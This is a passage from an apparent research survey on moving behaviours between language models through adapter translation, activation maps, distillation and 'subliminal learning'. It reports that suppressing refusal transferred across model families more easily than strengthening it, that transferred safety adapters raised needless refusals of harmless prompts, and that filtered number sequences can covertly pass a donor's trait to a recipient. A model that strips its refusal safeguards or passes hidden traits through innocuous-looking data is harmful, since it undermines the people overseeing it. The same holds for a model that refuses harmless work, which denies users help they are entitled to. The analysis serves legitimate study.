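Transferring updates for particular languages gave mixed results. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, which raised its scores on a translated version of MMLU by 7.7, 5.7 and 12.4 points. Adding the same updates to Llama 3.1 changed its scores by +4.7, −0.7 and +15.5 points. The Sinhala update probably didn't help because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. Llama 3.0 had scored no better than chance in Malagasy before fine-tuning, so transferring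 that update may be closer to installing a new ability than most transfers are.

Safety training also transfers from base models to their instruction-tuned versions. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Qwen, Gemma and Llama base models to resist misuse, then moved them unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions. The transferred adapters resisted most kinds of attack about as well as adapters trained directly on those versions, often with less harm to other abilities. The directly trained adapters did better against attacks spread over several turns, especially in Qwen.

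Models can also have the same architecture without having aligned weights. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) addresses this with re-basin, a technique that uses a network's symmetries to align one model's weights with another's before adding the update. The method needs no data or retraining, but it assumes that the architectures match.

### Methods that use only the weights

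Fine-tuning data is often private or lost, so several teams have tried to translate adapters using nothing but the weights of the two models. Most of these methods rely on singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and W maps each one to the output direction in the matching column of U. The diagonal entries of Σ are the factors by which W scales each input direction, from largest to smallest. A truncated SVD keeps only the r pairs of directions with the largest factors.

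The earliest methods were for image generators. LoRA-X trains a special adapter that changes only the strengths in Σ, so the update stays within directions that the donor's weights already use. This makes the adapter easier to move, but the method doesn't help anyone who already has an ordinary adapter. Dinh and colleagues point out that converting an existing adapter would mean retraining it on its original data, which was never released for several of the adapters they used.

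*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das et al., 2025) removed that restriction with ProLoRA. This method splits an ordinary adapter's update into a part inside the directions that the donor's weights use and a part outside them. It then projects the first part onto the directions that the recipient's weights use, and the second onto the remaining directions.

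Projecting an update removes some of its components and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't correct for a rotation between two models. ProLoRA can still work because its donor and recipient models are closely related, and it moves updates only between layers whose directions largely overlap. For example, one recipient, SSD-1B, is a smaller model distilled from the donor, Stable Diffusion XL.

Farhadzadeh and colleagues tested adapters that teach the model to draw one particular object, such as a certain backpack. On a measure of how closely the images resemble the object, SSD-1B scored 0.352 without an adapter and 0.539 with its own. Copying the donor's adapter unchanged into matching layers gave 0.475, and ProLoRA gave 0.501, so copying recovered 0.66 of the gain from SSD-1B's own adapter and ProLoRA recovered 0.80. SSD-1B had presumably never seen that backpack, so this is a fairly clear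 case of installation. However, most of the success came from the models' shared origin, since copying alone did so well.

Style adapters, such as one for origami, also transferred. The style distance between their images and those from the recipient's own adapter was largest in SSD-1B, at 0.013 to 0.025, compared with 0.001 to 0.006 in the other recipients. *Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a newer method preserved style better than direct reuse in most settings. The improvements were smaller in models with 14 billion parameters than in models with 1.3 billion.

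LoRASuite applies a similar idea to language models. According to *Cross-LoRA*, it builds a transfer matrix by comparing the two models' weights, but then briefly fine-tunes the transferred adapter on the recipient model. It also works only between models of the same architecture. *Cross-LoRA* aims to transfer adapters between different architectures without fine-tuning.

### The equations in Cross-LoRA

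The method has three steps, which it applies to each weight matrix that the adapter modifies:

1. Compute a truncated SVD of the donor's matrix and of the recipient's, keeping 320 directions from each.
2. Fit one matrix that turns the donor's output directions into the recipient's, and another that does the same for the input directions.
3. Use the aligned directions to project the donor's update into the recipient's weights.

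In the second step, U_s holds the donor's output directions and U_t the recipient's, and the method looks for the matrix P that makes ‖PU_s − U_t‖² as small as possible. The minimum is always zero. Because the columns of U_s are perpendicular and have length 1, U_sᵀU_s is the identity, so choosing P = U_tU_sᵀ gives

PU_s = U_tU_sᵀU_s = U_t

The "aligned" donor directions are therefore the recipient's own directions. The fit would be just as perfect if either model's weights were random, so it is no evidence that the models are compatible. The alignment only pairs the donor's strongest direction with the recipient's strongest, the second with the second, and so on, and directions with the same rank may have different functions.

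The third step has a different problem. After replacing the aligned directions with the recipient's own, the published formula for the new update becomes

ΔW_t = U_t(U_tᵀ ΔW_s V_t)V_tᵀ

If the recipient has a width of 3,072 and the donor is narrower, U_tᵀ has 3,072 columns but ΔW_s has fewer rows, so their product is undefined. If the widths are equal, the formula is valid, but it no longer includes the donor's directions and so can't pair them with the recipient's by rank. It becomes a filter like ProLoRA's, applied to models that don't share coordinates.

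A formula that used the pairing would be

ΔW_t = U_tU_sᵀ ΔW_s V_sV_tᵀ

This version has the right shape for any two widths and matches the general form T ΔW S. The software behind the published results moved adapters between models of different widths, so it can't be using the formula as printed. It may use this version or resize another way.

Truncation could also discard most of the adapter. *Cross-LoRA* argues that the loss is negligible as long as the number of directions kept is at least the adapter's rank, but even a rank-1 adapter can write along a direction outside the 320 that are kept. ProLoRA keeps the second part of the update for this reason. If an update to a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix pointed in random directions, projecting both sides onto 320 dimensions would leave about 10% of its length. Real updates aren't random, but a transferred adapter could still be much weaker than the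 original.

### What Cross-LoRA recovers

*Cross-LoRA* tested four recipient models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table covers two of the benchmarks. ARC-c consists of difficult school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Recipient | Benchmark | Base | Own adapter | Transferred adapter | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
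| LLaMA-3.2-3B | ARC-c | 68.38% | 70.82% | 70.65% | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ARC-c | 71.44% | 73.55% | 75.20% | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ARC-c | 81.29% | 81.72% | 81.30% | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ARC-c | 73.38% | 74.57% | 73.72% | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | HellaSwag | 56.57% | 60.92% | 56.67% | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HellaSwag | 52.54% | 51.00% | 52.54% | Undefined |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HellaSwag | 60.40% | 61.25% | 60.28% | −0.14 |
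| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HellaSwag | 49.80% | 51.80% | 49.95% | 0.08 |

Recovery has no meaning for Gemma on HellaSwag, because the model's own adapter made it worse.

Averaged across the paper's 16 results, transferred adapters improved on the base models by 0.67% in relative terms and trained adapters by 1.32%, so transfer achieved about half the gain of training. The paper instead reports averages of 0.848% and 0.976%, which would make transfer nearly as effective as training. The ARC-c results for LLaMA and Gemma account for 80% of the total gain from transfer. Without those two results, the average gain from transfer is 0.15%.

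The ARC-c gains of 2.3 points for LLaMA and 3.8 for Gemma might be real. ARC-c has roughly 1,000 evaluation questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Both scores in each comparison come from the same questions, so the standard error of the gain depends on how many answers changed. If only a tenth changed from right to wrong or back, it would be about 1 point, compared with about 2 points if the errors were independent, and both gains would look convincing. However, they are the two largest of 16 results, and some large differences should turn up by luck.

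The recovery of 0.02 for Qwen2.5-3B on ARC-c is almost meaningless because the model's own adapter gained only 0.43 points. The transferred adapter gained 0.01 points, about a tenth of one question. Scores from single runs would differ by whole questions, so these scores may be averages over several runs, or one of them may contain a small error.

HellaSwag is more informative. *Cross-LoRA* gives its size as about 39,000 questions, so the standard error is only about a quarter of a point. LLaMA's own adapter gained 4.35 points, which is large enough to measure recovery properly. The transferred adapter gained 0.10 points, so recovery was close to zero.

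Most of the adapters transferred in *Cross-LoRA* may have done very little. Twelve of the 16 transferred scores are within 0.3% of the base model's, and four are identical, including Gemma's on HellaSwag. This is a simpler explanation for the HellaSwag results than the paper's suggestion that the benchmark requires finer reasoning, which projection loses. That suggestion also fits poorly with the paper's own description of ARC-c as the test of multi-step reasoning and HellaSwag as a test of common sense.

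*Cross-LoRA* compares its method with simply resizing the donor's matrices, rather than with the obvious control, a random adapter of the same size. In a transfer from Qwen2.5-1.5B to LLaMA-3.2-3B, resizing scored 68.20% on ARC-c, slightly below the base model. On ARC-e, an easier set of science questions, resizing raised the base model's score from 82.60% to 83.20%, and *Cross-LoRA* raised it to 83.31%. LLaMA's own adapter lowered it to 82.29%. Alignment may therefore have helped on ARC-c, but it made almost no difference on ARC-e.

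The test would be more informative with better native adapters, because those in *Cross-LoRA* may have been undertrained and therefore easy to match. *Cross-LoRA* trained its adapters with a learning rate of 0.00001. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that standard LoRA scored much lower at that rate than at rates at least ten times higher.

*Cross-LoRA* also concludes that transfer works better between models with similar designs, such as LLaMA and Qwen, but its results with LLaMA-3.2-3B as the recipient don't consistently fit that conclusion. Averaged over three benchmarks, an adapter from Gemma, the least similar donor, gave the largest gain (2.63%), while one from Qwen2.5-3B caused a slight loss (−0.20%). The paper reports a 1.66% gain from Qwen2.5-1.5B, though its detailed scores work out to 1.39%. The published procedure seems to pair layers by number and skip any without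 a counterpart. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and LLaMA-3.2-3B has 28, so this would pair layers at different relative depths and drop the donor's last eight.

Independent tests of *Cross-LoRA* appear to be scarce. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes using the method to help protect benchmarks, but that proposal is not a test of it. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025), which appeared three months after *Cross-LoRA*, states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet moved adapters between language models without training. It uses an adapter that takes attention patterns as input, because these are more similar across models than activations are.

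### Translating with activations

Running the same inputs through both models shows much more clearly which directions correspond. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations to fit two maps for each layer, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. It allows only rotations, extended to handle different widths, so the maps can't stretch the update. The new update again has the form T ΔW S.

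They tested this on two image classifiers of different widths and eight datasets. The recipient averaged 58.76% before fine-tuning and 90.39% after its own. These are the gains from transferring the donor's update:

| Method | Gain in points | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Padding the matrices to fit | −0.26 | −0.01 |
| Random update, sent through the same maps | +0.21 | 0.01 |
| Unrestricted linear maps | −6.51 | −0.21 |
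| Rotations | +7.84 | 0.25 |

The recovery of 0.25 is better evidence of transfer than the recovery of 0.93, because the native gain was 31.63 points and the random update shows that the maps alone contributed almost nothing. Unrestricted maps probably failed because, with few examples, they can greatly amplify directions that hardly vary in the data.

Recovery also differed between datasets, from 0.39 for reading house numbers to 0.12 for recognising models of car. Fine-tuning improved the recipient by 51.9 points on house numbers but only 3.1 on cars, so there was much less for the transfer to recover on cars. Both are classification tasks, and nothing suggests that recognising cars has more connections.

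Dinh and colleagues used activations only to find a better starting point for further training. They moved adapters from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version that also handles images, by fitting a map S for A's inputs and leaving B unchanged. They then trained the adapter on each new task. Averaged over ten text tasks, accuracy was 1.17 points higher than with adapters trained from random values (95% interval 0.11 to 2.23). Starting from the mapped adapter gave accuracy 0.66 points higher than starting from the unmapped one, but this comparison covered only one of the four task orders behind the average. The map may therefore account for more than half of the small overall gain.

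### Refusal, reasoning and facts with one method

*Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing a narrow behaviour with a capability. Its adapters modify activations rather than weights, so they are not LoRA adapters, but like LoRA adapters they compute an addition from their input. At each chosen layer, the method converts the recipient's activation into the donor's coordinates, applies the donor's adapter, and converts the resulting change back.

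The maps come from 1,030 general prompts, fewer than the widths of the models (3,072 and 4,096 for the two Llama models), so each map can carry at most 1,030 directions. Any part of a behaviour outside those directions is lost in the transfer.

Wang and colleagues trained adapters to refuse disguised harmful requests, then exchanged the adapters between two Llama models. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to 2,000 prompts containing such requests.

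| Recipient | No adapter | Own adapter | Transferred adapter | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 28.6% | 20.4% | 1.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.3% | 12.2% | 16.4% | 0.78 |

The recovery of 1.98 is partly due to a poor native adapter. An earlier checkpoint of the 8B model's own adapter had reduced unsafe answers to 21.1%, and recovery measured against that checkpoint is 1.04. Using the best checkpoint as the baseline for the 3B model lowers its recovery to 0.58.

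The transferred adapters also caused more needless refusals. Of 221 harmless prompts that resembled attacks, the 8B model refused 3 without an adapter, 5 with its own and 10 with the transferred one. For the 3B model, the numbers were 7, 19 and 32. Some of the apparent gain in safety was therefore a general increase in caution. The transfer may have preserved the tendency to refuse better than the ability to judge when to refuse.

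For reasoning, the team trained adapters on 2,000 worked mathematics problems and moved them between models of different sizes within the Qwen and Llama families. The receiving models wrote longer answers and did better on tests of multi-step arithmetic and of tracking objects as people swap them. Some did about as well as with their own adapters. But the behaviour was unstable, and some models broke the required answer format, switched language or produced nothing useful. As with step-by-step steering vectors, much of the improvement probably came from eliciting a habit of writing out the working.

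Transfers between model families give less support to a simple division between refusal and reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that strengthening refusal and improving reasoning both became less effective between dissimilar architectures. Weakening refusal transferred better across families, though not into every model.

This result could fit the connectivity hypothesis if strengthening refusal involves more connections to the rest of the model than weakening it does. To strengthen refusal without making the recipient model refuse everything, the adapter has to work with the way that model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppressing refusal may only require acting on the shared control. But disrupting a safeguard may also take less precision than improving one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it didn't measure connectivity.

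Adapters trained on common-sense questions or on facts about fictional people fared worst. They improved the donor models modestly and the recipients hardly at all. Teaching a model invented facts is a clear case of installing new knowledge, since no recipient could have learned them beforehand. But the donors improved so little that, even if some of the facts had transferred, the recipients' gains would have been hard to measure.

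### Moving knowledge from a larger model

Tests with larger donor models provide more evidence that knowledge is hard to move through weights. In *Neural Incompatibility*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer knowledge and skills from Llama 2 13B Chat to Llama 2 7B Chat. They extracted the parts of the larger model's weights that seemed most important for a task, rather than using an adapter.

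Adding the extracted values to the smaller model without translation severely damaged its performance. Its MMLU score fell from 44.20% to 38.50% with the best method and to 22.95%, slightly below chance, with several others. With the best method, its success rate on one set of programming problems fell from 17.80% to zero. Tan and colleagues found that the extracted values were much larger than the changes normal fine-tuning makes and had little similarity to the smaller model's weights.

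They then trained a small network to convert the extracted weights, using fewer than 100 examples:

| Benchmark | 7B model | After transfer | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.20% | 44.40% | 52.90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.07% | 20.47% | 20.55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.05% | 14.63% | 18.75% |
| MBPP (programming) | 17.80% | 18.20% | 19.20% |

The average gain is 1.40 points. Tan and colleagues print 1.86, which is the total divided by three instead of four. Only mathematics improved noticeably. The gain on HumanEval is about one more problem solved out of 164. Tan and colleagues report that finding the best version of the converter took several attempts, so some of the improvement may come from choosing the best attempt.

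Training the converter on mathematics examples could improve the smaller model's mathematics without moving anything useful from the larger one, because the converter learns from those examples and the 7B model could already solve some of the problems. This result therefore does not establish that reasoning transfers better than knowledge, which would be the opposite of what one might expect from their connectivity.

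Another experiment started a LoRA adapter from the larger model's weights, then trained it on about 1,000 examples. This generally worked better than starting from random values, but starting from the 7B model's own weights was better still on all four benchmarks, by an average of 0.72 points. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) responds to these difficulties by aligning what the two models represent before the transfer.

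If the larger model's skills were transferring, a more skilled donor should help more. Tan and colleagues tested this with WizardCoder, a 13B programming model that solves 56.71% of the HumanEval problems, three times as many as the ordinary 13B model. When they used the converter to transfer WizardCoder's weights to the 7B model, it scored 14.02%, which was no improvement. When they used the weights as the starting point for an adapter, the 7B model scored 15.04%, compared with 15.44% when the donor was the ordinary 13B model. The 7B model evidently gained none of WizardCoder's additional skill.

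## Passing behaviour on through a model's outputs

In distillation, the recipient model trains on the donor's outputs. The two models can have completely different architectures, because distillation doesn't need the maps or projections that steering vectors and adapters depend on. Papers on distillation usually call the donor the teacher and the recipient the student.

If the outputs are text, the recipient learns to predict each token the donor wrote. If they are probabilities, it learns to match the donor's whole distribution over the next token. The distribution contains more information, but matching it requires the two models' vocabularies to correspond. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) explains that most work on distilling reasoning uses text, because companies often withhold their models' probabilities and different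 model families have different tokenizers.

### Retraining an adapter without its data

Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Trans-LoRA*, used distillation to move adapters whose original training data is no longer available. Unlike the methods that translate an adapter's weights, theirs trains a new adapter from the old one's answers:

1. While the original data is still available, train a filter to distinguish the real questions from imitations that the donor wrote.
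2. When a new model replaces the donor, show it five real examples and have it write more questions like them.
3. Keep only the questions that the filter classifies as real.
4. Have the donor answer those questions using its original adapter.
5. Train a new adapter for the recipient on the answers.

The team tested this within the Llama 2 and Gemma families and from Llama 2 7B to Gemma 7B. These are the results between families. BBH is a set of 27 reasoning tasks.

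| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B with its adapter | Gemma 7B alone | Gemma 7B with new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.32% | 37.75% | 44.12% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.89% | 60.45% | 61.22% |
| MBPP (programming) | 27.2% | 37.9% | 48.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.64% | 40.64% | 41.62% |

Changing model families did not obviously reduce the gain on BBH, which was 6.4 points here, compared with 5.6 from Llama 2 7B to 13B and 5.9 from Gemma 2B to 7B. Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the recipient with the transferred adapter did better than both the donor with its adapter and the recipient without one. However, they don't compare the transferred adapter with one trained for Gemma on the original data, so we can't calculate recovery.

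Much of the improvement may come from drawing out abilities Gemma already had. On the programming problems, Gemma gained 10.8 points by learning from a donor that was worse at them than Gemma was to begin with. This Gemma was a base model, so the examples may mainly have taught it how to present an answer.

The choice of questions also matters. In the transfer from Llama 2 7B to 13B, the recipient started at 37.85% on BBH. Distilling on random Wikipedia text left it at 37.32%, using only the five real examples gave 39.82%, and using unfiltered synthetic questions gave 41.95%. Adding the filter raised this to 43.41%. On one task, identifying what a pronoun refers to, the recipient generated questions with no correct option. Giving it fifteen examples instead of five improved accuracy by 13%. The method therefore depends on the recipient being able to generate valid questions for the task.

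### Reasoning in other model families

The best-known transfer of reasoning by distillation comes from the company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model, R1, on problems with checkable answers. The model began to write long solutions in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on R1's outputs, and they reasoned better than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

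The recipients were Qwen and Llama models, which differ from R1 in developer, tokenizer and architecture. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on programming and mathematical reasoning. Distillation also worked better than applying the same reinforcement learning directly to a small model.

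Some of this improvement probably came from more than eliciting abilities the model already had. When Venhoff and colleagues steered the base version of the 32B Qwen model, they recovered only 32% of the gain that training on R1's outputs had produced in school mathematics.

By 2026, distilling reasoning between families was routine. *Compress-Distill* (2026), for example, trains Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss models on reasoning from Qwen and gpt-oss donors. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on the outputs of three commercial models:

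| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain came from including the working. On the harder MATH problems, the working added only 0.8 to 5.1 points to the recipient's gain from answers alone. The starting score of 0.76% is so low that the base model may often have failed to give an answer in the expected form. If so, some of the large gain on GSM8K is also elicitation.

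A good solution from the donor is not always good training material for the recipient. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) rewrote the donor's reasoning to suit each of four recipients, and on two sets of questions all four did better with the rewritten reasoning than with the original. On one set, the original reasoning was less useful than the answers alone.

Differences between models also seem to matter when the recipient has to match the donor's probabilities closely. In on-policy distillation, the recipient writes the text and the donor supplies probabilities for each next token. *CompassOPD* (2026) used this method to train two versions of Qwen3-4B, one with a 4-billion-parameter donor and one with a 35-billion-parameter donor, both from the newer Qwen3.5 generation. The larger donor was much more capable, but the two recipients differed by only 0.1 points. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning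 for LLM Post-training* (2026) found that on-policy distillation between families improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model less than reinforcement learning did. Combining reinforcement learning with selective guidance from the donor worked best.

### Relearning a capability instead of moving it

Reasoning probably depends on more of a model than refusal does, yet distillation can pass it between very different architectures. This doesn't refute the connectivity hypothesis, which explains failure by a transferred part not fitting the parts it has to work with. Distillation transfers no parts. It trains the recipient, which can change the whole network, so whatever the training builds develops together with the parts around it.

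The closest biological comparison to passing behaviour on through outputs is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar abilities under similar pressures, often using different genes. Birds and bats can both fly, for example, but neither got a wing gene from the other. The hypothesis should therefore apply only to the direct transfer of components, such as stitched activations, steering vectors and translated adapters.

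A highly connected capability might still take more examples or computation to relearn through distillation than a narrow behaviour. Testing this would require distilling both into the same recipients and comparing how much training each needs, which none of these studies did.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that the data don't appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a donor to love owls and had it continue short sequences of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a recipient on the rest without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the recipient named owls much more often than before training.

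The effect can be very large, depending on how the recipient is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained recipients on 25,800 number sequences from a donor instructed to love cats. A recipient trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one trained by changing all the weights.

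Subliminal learning depends on how the model is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaked at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues corrected this by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank, and found that the effect declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Training all the weights could also produce the effect, but needed far more data.

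Nief and colleagues also showed that transfer depends on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a donor model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports preference rates near 100% in Llama 3.1 8B. A failed transfer between two models could therefore be due to the experimental settings.

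Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed between models with the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*.

### Why shared weights help

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that donor and recipient start from the same weights, and that acquiring a trait shifts the donor's weights by Δ. If the shift is small, the donor's outputs on unrelated inputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. One training step that brings the recipient's outputs closer to the donor's, using squared error, changes the recipient's weights by

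ηJᵀ(JΔ)

where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with Δ shows whether the recipient moves in the donor's direction:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the recipient away from the donor's shift. If the trait changed the unrelated outputs at all, the step moves the recipient some way along that shift.

For example, take a model with two weights whose unrelated output is the first weight plus twice the second, so J = (1, 2). Raising the first weight by 3 gives the donor its trait and also raises the unrelated output by 3. If η is 0.1, the weights of a recipient with the same weights change by 0.1 × 3 × (1, 2) = (0.3, 0.6), which includes a tenth of the change that gave the donor its trait. In a different model, J might be (−1, 2). Raising the output would then change the weights by (−0.3, 0.6), which lowers the first weight. That weight might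 also have nothing to do with the trait in this model.

The argument guarantees only the first step near the shared starting point, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied later steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their donor was a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs that played no part in its training. The recipient started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise.

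The recipient then recognised 55% of real digits on average, against about 10% by chance. The training steps pointed only very slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition (average cosine 0.0075), but did so 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component, accuracy fell to 10%, although the recipient matched the extra outputs just as well. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to longer training and found that the effect in this kind of network required shared starting weights.

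Language models are much more complicated, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers a compatible explanation. An instruction to love owls acts on the donor roughly like a steering vector, which makes it talk about owls and also has arbitrary effects on which numbers it picks. Filtering removes references to owls but leaves those arbitrary effects. A recipient with the same weights can reproduce them by learning a similar vector, and thereby acquire the preference. When the researchers removed the vector from the donor while it was writing numbers, almost none of the preference transferred.

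Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful. For instance, a donor that favours cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Random noise in the weights should weaken such meaningful associations. But when they added the same noise to donor and recipient, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests that much of the signal comes from accidental features of the weights, which would differ between separately trained models.

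### Weak transfer between different models

However, behaviour can transfer without shared weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* trained thousands of recipients on number sequences and compared them with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased donor. The table shows how many recipients had a stronger preference for the animal than every control did, and how much the probability of the animal's name typically rose in those recipients.

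| Donor and recipient | Recipients above every control | Median increase in those recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
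| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these shares are well above chance, so some preference passes between unrelated models. But the effect is usually far weaker, and the medians understate the difference because they leave out the recipients that didn't beat the controls. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the recipient's ability to predict ordinary text.

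Part of the signal comes from how often the donor uses each number, rather than from a hidden pattern in the sequences. When the researchers replaced the donor's numbers with random ones that matched only these frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect between copies of the same model remained in Pythia, and 5 to 36% in OLMo.

### Open and hidden content

Transfer between different models is more reliable when the donor's outputs reveal the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also used on-policy distillation to pass on a preference for bears, and succeeded in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The training text contained no bears, but the donor's next-token probabilities included one for the word "bear". In a version that used only the donor's most likely tokens, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M after the researchers removed animal names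 from the comparison, while some still passed between copies of the same model.

A related method, phantom transfer, replaces the numbers with a biased donor's answers to ordinary questions, filtered to remove references to the thing the donor favours. These answers can pass the donor's preference to a different model. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often identify.

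A preference for an animal is a narrow trait, yet it generally fails to pass through numbers between different base models, so narrowness is not sufficient for transfer. The same preference would presumably pass easily if the donor wrote essays praising owls. Worked solutions similarly show each step of the reasoning, so any recipient capable of learning those steps can do so with its own weights. A signal hidden in numbers passes only if the recipient's weights connect those numbers to the same trait as the donor's weights do.

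When donor and recipient do share a base model, hidden signals can carry more than simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a donor to count letters, then trained a recipient on its answers to unrelated instructions. The recipient's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the donor. They also taught a donor to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which the recipient could not have learned about beforehand. The recipient explained 38% of the variance in those outputs, against 92% for the donor and 27% for a simple linear formula. The recipient needed the donor's probabilities to do this, and training on the donor's text alone gave 0%. Whether hidden signals transfer a behaviour therefore seems to depend more on shared weights than on how simple the behaviour is.

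An animal preference may also be less isolated than it seems. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that recipients sometimes come to prefer things similar to the donor's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that preferences learned from numbers can affect the images a model generates.

Even if the preference has few connections, the signal in the numbers may depend on accidental details throughout the network. The preference could then be easy to move as a steering vector but hard to pass on through numbers. Its failure to pass between base models would reflect what the recipient needs to decode the signal, which can be very different from what it needs to prefer owls.
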